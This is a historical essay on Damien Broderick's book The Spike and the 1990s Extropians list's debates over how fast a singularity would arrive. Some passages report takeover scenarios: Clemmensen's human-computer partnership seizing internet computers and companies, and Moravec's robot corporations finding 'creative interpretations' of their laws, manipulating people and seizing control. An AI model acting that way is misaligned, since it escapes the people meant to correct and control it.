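# Damien Broderick and the Extropians mailing list in the 1990s

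## The Extropians list and the writing of The Spike

Damien Broderick (1944–2025) was an Australian science fiction writer and critic who also wrote popular science. By 1996 he was taking part in the Extropians email list, the main online meeting place for transhumanists in the 1990s. Transhumanists believe that humans should use technology to overcome their present limits, including ageing and death. In 1997 he published *The Spike*, a book for general readers about the possibility that accelerating technology would soon make the future impossible to foresee. Several members of the list appear in the book, two of them under false names, and one member later wrote that its core came from an argument on the list.

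### The Extropians

The list grew out of a magazine. Max More, a British philosophy student who had moved to California and changed his name from Max O'Connor, published the first issue of *Extropy* in 1988 with a fellow graduate student, T. O. Morrow. They meant the title as the opposite of entropy. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000), a wary portrait by an AI researcher who had a close friend in the movement, gives the first print run as 50 copies. The email list followed in 1991, the Extropy Institute in 1992 and the first conference in 1994, in Sunnyvale, California. *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0* (Hughes, 2002) records that Hans Moravec, a roboticist who expected machines to supersede people, gave the keynote. Eric Drexler, the founder of molecular nanotechnology (the building of goods atom by atom), also spoke. More conferences came in 1995 and 1997, but Hughes adds that most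 self-described Extropians had never met another one and knew each other through the list.

Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, thinks the list was perhaps more important than the conferences. Bostrom, a philosopher who later co-founded a second transhumanist organisation, writes that many people first encountered transhumanist views on the list in the mid-nineties. He says the quality of posts on the transhumanist lists varied ("putting it mildly"), but the best were well ahead of anything in printed books or journals. That made the subject close to ideal for a popular science writer.

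More set out the members' shared beliefs in *The Extropian Principles*, which he revised from time to time, and he posted version 2.6 on 25 July 1996 for newer subscribers (More, 1996). Its five headings are boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order. By spontaneous order More chiefly meant the free market, which he thought did not yet exist in a pure form anywhere. He held that no group of experts could run an economy and that coercion was unacceptable even for the good of the person coerced. McClellan (1995) wrote in *The Tomorrow People*, a cover story for the British *Observer*, that the Extropians wanted to privatise the oceans and the air. The only figures on the membership come from a poll of early 2002 that Hughes cites, in which 56 per cent of respondents called themselves libertarians or anarchists of some kind, more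 than 80 per cent were men, and over half were under thirty.

More's creed also has a sentence on the Singularity, as something that "some of us" expected. This sense of the term comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer at San Diego State University. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value, such as x = 0 for 1/x. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The reasoning went back to the statistician I. J. Good, who had pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than any person at all such work could design a better machine still, and so on. Vinge added a date and a memorable name for the point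 beyond which prediction fails.

Besides More, Moravec and Drexler, four people from this circle matter to Broderick's story. Eliezer Yudkowsky was an American teenager who wanted to hasten the Singularity. Robin Hanson, then training as an economist, wrote about the consequences of uploading, the copying of a person's mind into a computer. Anders Sandberg was a neuroscience student in Sweden. Dan Clemmensen predicted in May 1996 that the Singularity would arrive within a decade, and described himself as the most radical of them all.

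### Broderick arrives

Broderick was 52 in 1996, old for the Extropians list, and had been selling fiction since he was 20. His novel *The Dreaming Dragons* (1980) had won a Ditmar, one of the two main Australian science fiction awards. Rich Horton's *Damien Broderick, April 22, 1944* (2025), in Black Gate, says Broderick probably coined the term "virtual reality" in another novel, *The Judas Mandala* (1982). He had a doctorate on the language of science and literature, and had just published *Reading by Starlight* (1995), a study of postmodern science fiction. He made his living by writing and was also a research associate at the University of Melbourne. His *The Spike, minting, uploads and me* (1997) describes that arrangement as barter: the university covered his email and photocopying, and in return it could count his publications.

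His earliest traceable post, *The prospect of immor(t)ality* (Broderick, 1996), dates from 21 September 1996. In it he supposed that the Singularity would come between 2030 and 2080, so that people already alive had some hope of surviving until medicine could make them young again. He asked how that hope would affect their willingness to take risks, and whether anyone would still die for the flag or would push someone else forward instead. He apologised in case the list had already discussed the question.

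Broderick may have been reading the list for months or years before this apology, though it sounds like a newcomer's. The public archive does not show when he joined, because it starts only in July 1996, when the list moved to a new server. More wrote on 11 August 1996 that he had almost everything from the previous five years, mostly on floppy disks, and he backed Hanson's proposal for volunteers to track down the old contributors and ask permission to publish. Twelve days later, in *Extropians list archives*, More (1996) was still asking who had volunteered. Broderick also read a separate transhuman list that was running at the time and shared some of the same members.

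### "You heard it here first"

The book first comes up on 1 December 1996, in a thread Yudkowsky had prompted. A few days earlier, in *Nanotechnology*, Yudkowsky (1996) had sent the list a letter addressed to someone who had praised nanotechnology in *Fortune*. He complained in the letter that the Extropians had debated making contact and then done nothing. Members began to discuss a form letter for such occasions, and Yudkowsky remarked that a catchy name and a simple definition would help the idea of the Singularity spread.

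Broderick's post of 1 December 1996 offered him a name. His forthcoming book on the Singularity was about half written, he said, and he was "accelerating exponentially". Its title was *The Spike*, after the shape of a steep curve of progress. He still used Vinge's term a good deal but thought his own was shorter and easier for people without physics or mathematics. He expected the book to be one of the first to bring these ideas to a general audience, and both he and his publisher hoped for a huge one, so the new word might take off as well. (It never displaced Vinge's.)

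Half an hour later Broderick was arguing with Yudkowsky about *Flowers for Algernon*, and this exchange left a visible trace in the book. In the story, an operation gives a man called Charlie brilliant intelligence that he then loses. Yudkowsky had written that Charlie should have seen this coming, because if simple surgery could raise intelligence without any drawback, evolution would have found the same trick long ago. Broderick replied, also on 1 December 1996, that the story is a tragedy and needs that ending, and that the same logic would rule out anaesthetics. The book's index lists "Algernon" at page 216, the first of the seven pages that Broderick gave to Yudkowsky.

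He later said that he wrote the original book in 1996, but that date can only be approximate. He still had half of it to write that December, and the index has an entry for Dolly the cloned sheep, whose birth was announced in February 1997. He was therefore writing the book during the months when he is known to have been active on the list.

### Clemmensen's claim and the index

In October 1997 a subscriber named Steve Pruitt asked what *The Spike* was about. Clemmensen replied on 4 October with a synopsis and a short history. He wrote that "a bunch of us" had begun discussing the Singularity the year before, with one party expecting an abrupt change and the other a slower "swell". Broderick, he wrote, had "converted this discussion into the core of the book", made it much more coherent, and added excellent material, mainly on Moravec and Drexler. Clemmensen added that essentially everyone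 in the discussion was in the index and that many were quoted at length.

Broderick answered the next day. He thanked Clemmensen for the summary and corrected him on one point (he was not a professor), but he let the account of the book's origin stand, which is some evidence for it. However, Clemmensen was obviously fond of a book in which he featured "quite a bit", and the discussion he remembered probably began before the archive does. His own essay on the Singularity is dated 20 April 1996. Broderick certainly read it, because when Clemmensen lamented in 2002 that it was lost, Broderick (2002) posted a copy in *Paths to the Singularity*. It is not known whether he found it through the list in the spring of 1996 or came across it later.

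The index allows a rough test. Broderick posted all of it to the list on 15 August 1997 so that people could see whether they were mentioned (Broderick 1997, *SPIKE*). The table shows how many pages the index lists for each person. Clark's count combines the entries under his own name and his alias.

| Person | Place in the story | Pages | Longest unbroken run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eric Drexler | Published books on nanotechnology | 71 | 60–83 |
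| Vernor Vinge | Published essay and fiction | 36 | 124–128 |
| Hans Moravec | Published books on robots | 25 to 29 | 235–243 |
| Lyle Burkhead ("Augustine") | List member | 18 | 111–116 |
| John K. Clark ("Pelagius") | List member | 15 | 99–105 |
| Dan Clemmensen | List member | 14 | 95–100 |
| Robin Hanson | List member | 14 | 175–182 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | List member | 11 | 216–222 |
| Anders Sandberg | List member | 8 | two pages |
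| Max More | Founder of the movement | 3 | none |

(Moravec's figure is a range because one of his entries reads "182 187", with neither a comma nor a hyphen.)

By these numbers, Drexler has far more pages than anyone else. The six list members below Moravec in the table have 59 different pages combined, fewer than Drexler alone, while Drexler and Moravec together have well over 90. Clemmensen was wrong if "the core of the book" means most of it.

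The runs of pages support him better. Drexler's long stretch, pages 60 to 83, mentions none of the six and looks like a straightforward exposition of his nanotechnology, which Broderick renamed "minting". From page 95 to page 123, at least one of the six appears on 21 of the 29 pages. This is where Broderick presented the argument between "Pelagius" and "Augustine", named after two theologians who disagreed about human perfectibility. Hanson appears on eight pages in a row in the part on uploading, among entries such as "Upload population explosion" and "Illicit copying", and Yudkowsky appears on seven pages. So the list supplied the central argument about minting and two later set pieces, while Drexler's books provided the groundwork and Moravec's robots had their own stretch near the end. "Core" is a fair word for the list's contribution if it means the middle of the book, and perhaps also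 if it means the part where people disagree.

More's three pages are the oddest figure in the table, since he had founded the movement, ran the Institute and wrote the creed. Sandberg, a student, has more than twice as many. "Extropians" as a group have 13 pages, but there is no entry for the Institute, the magazine or the Principles. Broderick seems to have wanted the list's arguments about machines and timetables and to have been much less interested in its doctrine. His politics may be part of the reason, since he did not share the Extropians' faith in markets.

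These counts are a crude measure, because an index entry records only that a name occurs on a page. A passing mention counts the same as a page of quotation, and two people may appear on one page because one is talking about the other. Drexler's name is also on ten of Burkhead's 18 pages, as one would expect in a dispute about Drexler's technology, so the index alone can't show whether those pages mainly concern Burkhead or Drexler. The back matter inflates the totals a little. Entries on pages 269 to 271 run in alphabetical order of author, as a bibliography would, and page 257, which names Drexler, Moravec and most of the list members but not More, is probably a page of acknowledgements. The index also omits footnotes, as Broderick warned, including one on page 261 that Yudkowsky (1997), in *Review of "The Spike"*, told list members made "trenchant yet blunt comments" about them.

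The index also can't show where Broderick got a person's views. Clemmensen's claim was about a discussion, but the index lists people. Yudkowsky's review mentions quotations from his essay *Staring Into the Singularity* and six pages condensed from forty of his, so that section draws at least as much on an essay as on anything he said in a thread. It is harder to tell when the mailing list led Broderick to a book. The list's regulars had been reading Drexler and Moravec for years, and both men's books are among the first ten in More's recommended reading. If a conversation on the list sent Broderick back to *Engines of Creation*, the index would credit Drexler.

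Broderick also had sources outside the list. Vinge told him directly why he chose the word "singularity", and Broderick's post of 30 July 2001 quotes the remark from the book. *Excerpts from The Spike* (Broderick, 2001) describes a talk that Vinge gave to computer scientists in San Diego in February 1995, and the 1997 index already lists that San Diego society on page 42. Broderick also found a 1961 magazine article by G. Harry Stine independently of the list. In it, Stine accused science fiction writers of timidity and told them to look at the curves. One entry in Broderick's index, among Stine's pages, is "Near infinite speeds by 1982". When a member recommended the article to the list, Broderick replied in a post of 2 December 1996 that he was already citing its "absurd hyper-predictions" and had recently asked Stine about them, and that Stine had not backed down.

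### The book's fortunes

Reed Books published *The Spike* in Australia in August 1997, and Broderick talked himself hoarse in interviews. In a post on 13 August 1997, he described telling a radio presenter in Perth that nanotechnology would remake the whole economy within fifty years and that machines smarter than people would augment the brain. She asked what people would be wearing in 2050. He used the story to defend the book's tone after Yudkowsky had complained that it contained too much pretended shock. Broderick said the tone might grate on readers who already knew the ideas, but readers who started from the question about clothes needed a gradual introduction.

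The Spike was harder to sell in America, where Reed had no distributor. Amazon would not stock it, so members of the largely American list had to order it by email from an Australian bookshop that had listed the author as "Damie". Cornell University Press showed interest but withdrew because the book was not academic enough. Simon & Schuster rejected it, saying a similar book was already on the way, which Broderick chose to take as encouragement.

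A revised American edition finally appeared in 2001. Broderick's post of 27 January 2001 lists the changes: an easier opening, newer examples, and a long closing chapter summarising what various thinkers believed about how and when a singularity would happen, ending with Yudkowsky. The argument between "Pelagius" and "Augustine" remained in the middle of the book. Broderick wrote that he had not heard from Burkhead, and that Clemmensen, whom he still quoted, seemed to have "fallen off the transhuman map".

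In 1996 Broderick had said only that the book would be one of the first on the Singularity for general readers; later he called it the first book-length treatment. John Smart, a teacher who ran a website on the subject, agreed. In a text that Molloy forwarded to the list on 3 September 2000, Smart described *The Spike* as the only book so far "overtly about the Singularity", though more a survey than a thesis. He thought Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* was implicitly about the same thing, and he also recommended Gregory Paul and Earl Cox's *Beyond Humanity*, on the evolution of future minds. Paul and Cox also appear in Broderick's index. Drexler and Moravec had covered much of the ground in the 1980s. *The Spike* therefore has a modest claim to be the first whole book about Vinge's idea under that name, and nobody on the list seems to have proposed an earlier one.

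*The Spike* made Broderick a recognised figure in the field. When Hanson organised a debate on Vinge's idea in 1998, he invited 34 people to comment before opening the discussion to the whole list for two weeks in September, and *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* names Broderick among them. The book drew few Australians to the Extropians. Broderick's post of 23 August 1998 told another subscriber that the two of them were probably the only ones in Melbourne. *Oz & extropian fiction* (Broderick, 1997) replied to a man who had heard part of a radio interview about the book and meant to buy a copy, but he was already on the list. The one clear convert is Michael Fitzgerald, a Melbourne teacher and cab driver with a degree in French literature. In a post of 4 November 1998, he wrote that *The Spike* had "smitten/bitten" him, and that he was drowning in the physics, thrilled,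 and grateful that everyone was so friendly.

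## How fast the change would come

Most people in the debate that Broderick included in *The Spike* expected technology to produce minds better than human ones, but they disagreed about how quickly. Dan Clemmensen thought the decisive step would take days or weeks and would start with one person at a computer. Max More and Anders Sandberg thought the change would take years at least and involve a great many people. Members of the list called this slower change a "swell". Clemmensen had borrowed Broderick's word "spike" for his own side, but Broderick declined to join either.

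### Clemmensen's sudden break

Clemmensen was a systems architect who worked with data communications equipment. In *Paths to the Singularity*, the 1996 essay that Broderick saved and reposted, he argued that progress had been exponential for centuries because more and more people contributed to it, with better and better tools. Occasionally an invention such as movable type or the computer raised the rate itself. He thought the next such threshold would be different because whatever crossed it could quickly produce more of them.

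He doubted that artificial intelligence would be the first to surpass human intelligence, because it still seemed to need conceptual breakthroughs. He thought a person working with a computer could do it without any, and that only the software was missing. The person would set goals, spot patterns and make decisions, while the computer stored, retrieved, calculated and turned the results into moving pictures. He had the video game *Doom* in mind, and thought the person could respond with a joystick and a microphone. The partnership had to be only modestly better than the cleverest human at technical creativity, which was all he meant by intelligence. It would use that advantage to improve its own software, and the improved version would be better at making further improvements.

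Clemmensen estimated that the partnership would take over and optimise the internet's computers within a few hours. It would then buy control of suitable companies and order automated machine tools, which he thought a merely human intelligence could do in three weeks at most. He refused to predict anything beyond that. The 2001 edition of *The Spike* quotes his version of the first night, in which a student, probably at MIT, is programming at 2 a.m. when he should be studying for an English exam. By six he is running on the whole web, and by the close of trading he controls a collection of companies. Broderick observed that this sounded less like a superintelligence than "a perfectly ordinary person with a powerful tool at his disposal".

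The forecast was for some time before 1 May 2006, and Clemmensen gave an odd reason not to believe it. He argued that technology was advancing exponentially or faster, so most of the necessary change would come in the final year, and it was illogical to agree with anyone who named a date a decade ahead. Broderick called the date preposterous but found this reasoning persuasive. The reasoning is weaker than it looks, because if progress doubles every ten years, the final year supplies only about 7 per cent of the total. For the final year to supply more than half, progress must already be doubling in less than a year, which is close to what Clemmensen had to prove.

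Two years later, in a post of 6 May 1998, Clemmensen admitted that he had picked one human, an instant change and a single resulting entity from a wide range of possibilities without saying much about the others. He also offered a better analogy than the mathematical one. A liquid cooled below its freezing point can stay liquid until a seed crystal drops in, then solidify at once. The internet's computing power was the liquid, and a program that nobody had yet written was the crystal. The analogy explains how a tiny cause could have a huge and sudden effect, but it assumes that the internet was in such a state, which was the point at issue.

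### The swell

In a post of 8 May 1998, Sandberg agreed that people working with computers were the most likely route, but he doubted that one tool could take its inventor the whole way. If a program became very good at designing software, the user interface would soon become the bottleneck, and removing it would take progress in a different field. No single person can build a car from scratch, he wrote, because that requires skills such as mining, metalworking, electronics and chemistry, but industry can because thousands of people share the knowledge. A superintelligence would need at least as wide a range, with whole communities testing different solutions in parallel. New hardware also takes time to build, mistakes are costly, and people sleep for a third of their lives. He guessed that the change would take a few years. He added that inventors becoming gods the day after their discovery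 made good science fiction, and that he remembered writing something like that in the third grade.

Clemmensen's post of 9 May 1998 sets the two positions side by side, and Sandberg accepted the comparison.

| | Spike | Swell |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | One person, or a few at most | Much of the research community, perhaps all of society |
| How long it takes | Days or weeks | Perhaps a decade |
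| What results | One superintelligence | Probably many |

Sandberg clarified the disagreement in a reply later that day. He argued that a spike needs a technique that raises general intelligence, so that its user can, for example, quickly master nanotechnology when hardware becomes the obstacle. If such techniques mostly improve particular skills, it is quicker to give them to existing nanotechnologists.

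Clemmensen conceded that history favoured the swell. Movable type, the computer and the graphical interface had all amplified human intelligence, and none had set off a spike. He answered that a spike can happen only once, so history is no guide. That may be true, but it also means that no past failure could count against his view. He made a better argument in July, when he pointed out that computers had only recently begun to help build the next generation of computers. He thought software development was still so unproductive that it was not unreasonable to expect a breakthrough.

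More based his scepticism more on economics. In a comment he wrote that year for Robin Hanson's debate on Vinge, he accepted that machines would reach human-level intelligence but doubted the predicted consequences. He argued that human cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not managed to increase it. Even a superintelligence, he wrote, would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and companies, and businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved. He thought enormous gains in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries, and he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". His point about cognitive scientists is the weaker one, because a program might be able to edit its own code in a way that people cannot edit their brains. His point about money and institutions does not depend on how the machine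 became intelligent.

### One curve on two scales

Broderick entered the argument because of his word "spike". In *Spike or Swell*, Broderick (1998) told Clemmensen on 10 May that he had meant it only as a synonym for Vinge's Singularity. For him the essential idea was that exponential change creates a horizon beyond which nobody can see or usefully speculate. He did not expect the rupture to come overnight or even within a year, though he asked who could know in advance. He thought the horizon would recede as people approached it. From where he stood it looked like a wall, and he could not tell whether it was swelling or rising straight up. He hoped his "poor decaying body" would last until the swell could carry him up the spike.

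Sandberg answered that Clemmensen's use of the word worked rather well. He said prediction horizons were so far irrelevant to the discussion, which concerned only speed and bootstrapping, the process by which an intelligence improves itself.

The question came up again on 25 February 2001, when More (2001), in *The non-existence of posthumans*, called himself "something of a Singularity skeptic" who expected a powerful swell. Broderick (2001), in *That swell spike*, replied the same day that this was a matter of perspective. He had thought of the image of a spike while sketching technological curves that stayed fairly flat for thousands of years and then turned sharply upwards in the last few centuries or decades. On a graph covering such a long period, the swell that people live through looks like a spike.

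To use invented figures, a quantity that doubles every ten years doubles ten times in a century and so grows 1,024-fold. On a graph covering a thousand years, about 99.9 per cent of the growth falls in the last hundred, so the line looks flat until it rises steeply at the right-hand edge. But people living through that last century would still see one doubling per decade, as their ancestors had.

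This is a good answer to More, since a surge lasting several decades would look abrupt on a graph of all history. But a graph of steady doubling has the same shape wherever it ends, so one that ended five hundred years earlier would also show a spike at its right-hand edge. That fits the idea of a receding horizon, but fits much less well with Broderick's conviction that the Spike would change everything for ever.

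A thousand-year graph is no answer to Clemmensen's claim about cause, which was that one person would start the process and each gain would make the next one easier. A change that takes three weeks looks the same on such a graph as one that takes thirty years, but the difference decides whether anyone else has time to take part. Sandberg had made the same observation about scale in 1998, when he wrote that from far away it might look as if a small fraction of humanity transcended almost immediately. He treated this as a remark about appearances and went on arguing about what would happen close up.

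An equation from growth economics makes the difference plain. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, discusses it among many others:

X′(t) = gX(t)^φ

Here X is the stock of knowledge, X′ is how fast it grows, g is a constant, and φ measures how much existing knowledge helps to produce more. If φ equals 1, knowledge doubles at regular intervals, as in the illustration. If φ is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If φ is above 1, each takes less time, and X becomes infinite on a definite date. With φ at 2 and a first doubling of ten years, the next takes five years and the one after that two and a half, so infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. Clemmensen's "hyper-exponential" curve corresponds to φ rising above 1 once tools begin to improve themselves. Changing the scale of the graph cannot turn exponential growth into hyper-exponential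 growth, or the reverse.

The infinity need not be taken literally, since Sandberg notes that such a model can fit well for a time and then fail as other factors intervene. He is more favourable to the spike in his paper than he had been in his posts. He concludes that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth, and that extremely rapid growth becomes likely if minds can be copied. Hanson had made the opposing case in 1998, arguing that people make the easiest improvements first, so the next ones are harder. He wrote that better computers had in effect made engineers smarter for decades, but Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip) had not sped up, because the design problems had become harder too. The dispute depends on which effect is larger, and neither side had a measurement in the May 1998 exchange.

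Broderick's agnosticism was therefore reasonable. In Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, the intelligences of the solar system vanish almost overnight, and Broderick believed that Yudkowsky expected something similar. Broderick himself did not know what delays "the balkiness of the world" would impose on repeated upgrades. More and Sandberg expected such delays to slow the change, and Broderick said he was hoping for a swell that people could surf.

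### Trusting the curves

Both sides assumed that progress would continue. In October 1997 Yudkowsky gave 2008 as the most probable date for the Singularity, using what he called his "oddest calculating method yet". He reckoned that between 1980 and 1995 the expected date had moved from 2035 to 2020, a year earlier for each year that passed. At that rate, the expected date would match the current year in about 2008. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, replied that in his experience the Singularity stayed 20 to 30 years in the future, and he asked for evidence of what anyone had predicted in 1980. Yudkowsky's post of 5 October 1997 quotes the exchange.

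Finney also expected computer technology to hit "a big wall" within ten years. He called this "our old friend, the S curve". Such growth is nearly exponential at first and then slows as it approaches a ceiling, as when a population fills an island. Broderick replied the next day with a passage from *The Spike* in which Hans Moravec argues that chip engineers are too gloomy because they see every problem with the current method and have no time for the alternatives in research laboratories. When the current method falters, Moravec said, one of those alternatives jumps ahead and begins a new cycle. Personal computers had gone from 10 million instructions per second in 1993 to over 100 million in 1997, and he saw no reason for a slowdown for several decades. "Every curve saturates," Broderick added, but he thought it plausible that new curves would continue the growth.

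A week later he posted the book's treatment of G. Harry Stine, whose 1961 article had predicted near-infinite speeds by 1982. According to *STINE* (Broderick, 1997), Stine compounded the error when he considered the enormous energy such speeds would need. He consulted his energy curve and found that by 1981 one man would control as much energy as the sun generates. Broderick concluded that Stine had drawn idle curves through four or five quite different historical trends. He wrote that athletes break records every year, but nobody concludes that one of them will eventually run a mile in a tenth of a second.

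Broderick wrote that "perhaps" the same objection did not defeat the Spike, but his reason, that plenty of things were going on and would not stop, was weak. Moravec's argument is better because it includes a mechanism, which Stine lacked. That mechanism had funding, and named successors such as electron beams were already in the laboratory. But the argument applies only to computing hardware, and getting from fast chips to superior minds takes a separate argument. Broderick seems to have known this. The 2001 edition rates ideas for "bogosity" on a scale where evolution scores zero and the flat earth ten, and it gives the rising curve of science towards the Singularity a provisional five.

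### Hanson's debate and "Terrible Angels"

Hanson invited 34 people to the 1998 debate on Vinge's idea. Thirteen sent comments, and Vinge replied to them before the mailing list joined in on 6 September. Clemmensen, the most specific advocate of a sudden break, was invited but was not among the 13.

Broderick's contribution placed the Spike around 2050, or perhaps as early as 2020. He called it "a profoundly suspect suggestion", uncomfortably like religious prophecies of the end of the world, and said that nobody would be hurled into it within the next decade. To clear things up he borrowed three meanings of "Singularity" from Sandberg. One was the Transcension, in which people become something completely different and unknowable. Another was the Inflexion Point, where the great S-curve of progress stops accelerating and begins to level off. The last was the Wall or Prediction Horizon, the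 date after which events are too strange to predict or understand. Sandberg thought the Transcension the most dangerous of them, because it ended discussion in the way that "It is the Will of God" does among believers. Broderick took Vinge to mean only the Wall, and asked for "hard thinking and public dialogue" in place of reverence. (He spent much of the remaining space defending very long lives.)

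Hanson thought the Wall had the same fault. He could see no sharp horizon, only the usual fog of possibilities, and he complained that the word "unknowable" was stopping clever people from thinking further. His objection counts against Broderick's position more than anything Clemmensen wrote does. If nobody can usefully speculate beyond the horizon, there is little to discuss in a public dialogue, and Broderick speculated beyond it in the same comment.

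Vinge agreed that a prediction horizon was part of what he had meant, and said he had never claimed that anything would become infinite. He thought a very fast transition was most likely, but hoped for a slow one, which he considered much safer. On 16 September Hanson gave up trying to keep everyone to Vinge's own concept. He told the list that it had turned out to mean little more than that big changes would come with superhuman minds. Sandberg later counted nine meanings in use, which still included the prediction horizon and the inflexion point.

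Broderick still held that the future could not be predicted beyond a certain horizon. In "Terrible Angels", his 2012 essay on the Singularity and science fiction for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, he described the future as a series of accelerating S-curves, each replacing the last as it flattens. He concluded that there would be "no pattern of reasoned expectation to be mapped". That does not quite follow, because a regular succession of S-curves is itself a pattern, and Moravec had been making forecasts from it. Broderick also reported in the essay that Stine had told him in 1996 that science fiction was still too conservative.

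### How the forecasts have fared

Clemmensen rejoined the list in July 2001. In *Re-introducing Dan Clemmensen* (2001), he stood by his date of 2006 but recalled telling Broderick to disregard any prediction more than a year ahead. His cable connection had just arrived, four years after the company first promised it, and he joked that only the inertia of cable and telephone companies could delay the Singularity. May 2006 passed without a Singularity, and so did Yudkowsky's date of 2008. More cautious forecasts sometimes failed too. *The Spike* described as "modest" a British Telecommunications forecast that the average Western lifespan would reach a century by 2020. Broderick's own date of around 2050 is still open. In 2025 More published essays called "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" and "The Non-Singular Singularity" in his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, so he had evidently not changed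 his mind.

Clemmensen's mechanism has held up better than his predicted date, because AI systems now do some of the work of improving AI. How much they speed up that work is less clear, and this is what Clemmensen and Sandberg disagreed about.

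## Superhuman machines: Broderick, Yudkowsky and Moravec

Members of the Extropians list disagreed about whether life with superhuman machines was worth discussing. Hans Moravec described it in detail, including severance pay. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought most such descriptions were a waste of time and wanted people to work out how to reach that future. Broderick included Moravec's ideas in *The Spike*, and Yudkowsky complained the month the book came out.

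### Moravec's Exes

In *The Age of Robots*, a June 1993 essay meant for his next book, Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted that robots would do nearly all the work by about 2050. Fully automated companies would compete for customers, who would live on the taxes the companies paid. The companies would be far cleverer than their customers, but Moravec thought people could stay in charge because they would keep the vote and could set the companies' goals. A company's reasoning might be very powerful, but a much simpler part of it would rate outcomes as good or bad, and lawmakers could write that part. He suggested an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the fictional rules that stop robots from harming people. It might contain all of corporate law, with weightings to settle conflicts. Further clauses would make companies act together against a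 rogue company and split up when they grew too big.

Moravec thought people would be harder to control, since nobody could install laws in them. A human who replaced body and brain with robotic parts could become as dangerous as an outlaw company. He thought a ban would drive such conversions underground, while complete freedom might leave transformed humans trampling the planet. As a compromise, he proposed letting people improve their biology within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted more would have to give up legal standing as a human being, including the vote, the income, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get enough money for a comfortable homestead in space and absolute freedom there. Voters might let emigrants leave behind a copy of themselves, altered to prefer staying.

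Moravec called these post-biological people "Exes". *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec* describes some of their possible bodies as giant robotic bushes with trillions of atom-sized fingers. Moravec told Blair, the interviewer, that as robots spread outwards, the ones nearer Earth would have no room to expand and would have to compete by thinking, until they turned themselves almost entirely into computers. In the book extract printed with the interview, this region becomes an expanding cyberspace that absorbs whatever it meets, including early Exes in their starships, who carry on as simulations without noticing. Moravec based this idea on the Bekenstein bound, a physical limit on how much information a given space and mass can hold. He reckoned that one human body could in principle store the living worlds of a thousand galaxies.

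The weakest part of the scheme is the control of the companies. Moravec admitted that they might find "creative interpretations" of their laws, so the laws would need a period of tuning. This assumes that people would notice a clever misreading and still be able to correct it, but in the same essay Moravec expected the companies to manipulate their customers "like adults redirecting toddlers".

Moravec discussed these ideas on the list. *Extropians Digest* (1993) contains his reply of 26 July to Robin Hanson, who suspected that Moravec had put a peaceful socialist Earth beneath a ruthless scramble in space because he was torn between two visions of the future. Moravec answered that the easiest outcome was for robots to seize control at the first opportunity, which would make biology "a dead duck". His arrangement delayed this a little, "but only for chapter 4". He promised to post the outcome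 from the start of chapter 5, and the same issue lists a message called "after The Age of Robots". More included the essay, *The Age of Robots* (1994), in the proceedings of the first Extropy Institute conference.

Moravec did post to the list, but three years before Broderick's earliest traceable message, and no later post by him has turned up. Members in Broderick's time knew him mainly through his writing, and by 1997 they were getting his news second-hand. That April, in *FYI*, Leitl (1997) forwarded a note from another list in which Moravec said he was "working like crazy" on the book and might still change its title. In May 2000, in *Moravec article available*, Bradbury (2000) recommended one of Moravec's articles as nothing much new for "list oldies" but a great introduction for newcomers.

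Broderick was one of the people who recommended Moravec's work. When a list member asked in November 1997 whether Moravec was a good place to start, Broderick said yes and mentioned that Moravec's new book was long delayed. Because of the delay, *The Spike* described the Exes before Moravec's book went on sale. Broderick must have worked from the essay, the published extracts or a draft.

### Yudkowsky's four disputes

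Yudkowsky reviewed *The Spike* for the list on 12 August 1997. He called it a fine book but wrong, adding that "wrong, but interesting and informative" was the most anyone could hope for in a book about the future. The things that had delighted him included the Exes and the distinction between different meanings of the Singularity. He declared himself an "unabashed student and advocate" of the Transcension, in which people become something unknowable. He then listed four points he disputed.

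Yudkowsky had suggested tinkering with children's brains, and Broderick had written that the idea horrified him. After reading this, Yudkowsky spent "a frantic day" writing an essay called "The Ethics Of Cognitive Engineering". He did not withdraw the suggestion in his review of Broderick's book, and he sounds rather pleased to have shocked people. It bothered him more that the book included his dramatic conclusions but not all the technical paragraphs behind them. He now understood why Drexler repeated himself in *Engines of Creation*. Because other writers will quote a conclusion out of context, it has to include a summary of the reasoning behind it. This is good advice for anyone who expects to be popularised, but it does not answer Broderick. He was presumably horrified by the experiment itself, and a child cannot consent to one.

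Yudkowsky also disliked Broderick's pose of shock, and blamed it on the influence of Ed Regis, a science writer who had harped on the hubris of the people he wrote about. Yudkowsky thought hubris was the wrong emotion for the Singularity, which he saw as more like a tidal wave rushing at everyone "whether we say yea or nay". He thought the book was good where it conveyed that feeling. The next day, Broderick defended his pose as a help to newcomers.

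The most serious dispute was over life after the Singularity. Broderick was still trying to describe it in human terms, and Yudkowsky hated that. He said that nobody could work out what that life would be like, and that it didn't matter, since people could leave the question to their future selves. Their job now was to figure out how to get there. He thought that careful speculation about being uploaded into a computer would not help anyone understand the Singularity, and that any guesses would be wrong, however strange they were. He conceded that this meant disagreeing with the premise of the whole book. His position is also hard to reconcile with his pleasure in the Exes, who are a guess of the same kind.

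Yudkowsky's last complaint was that Broderick was too judgemental at times and biased towards his own political position, which Yudkowsky took to be a middle road between socialism and capitalism. Broderick had quoted a sentence or two of Yudkowsky's that sounded socialist, leaving out the sentences before them. Yudkowsky said he was really trying to think up economies that would be to capitalism what capitalism was to socialism.

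He called all of these minor flaws. He pointed out that Broderick had been writing a book and "wasn't launching a project to design a Power". "Power" was the list's word for an intelligence far above the human level.

### Hands on the reins

Broderick explained why he discussed the aftermath in his comment for Hanson's 1998 debate. He wrote that if people put off thinking about the path to the Spike because it seemed too frightening or too silly, they would "lose the chance to keep our hands on the reins". He wanted the public to consider such machines before anyone built them.

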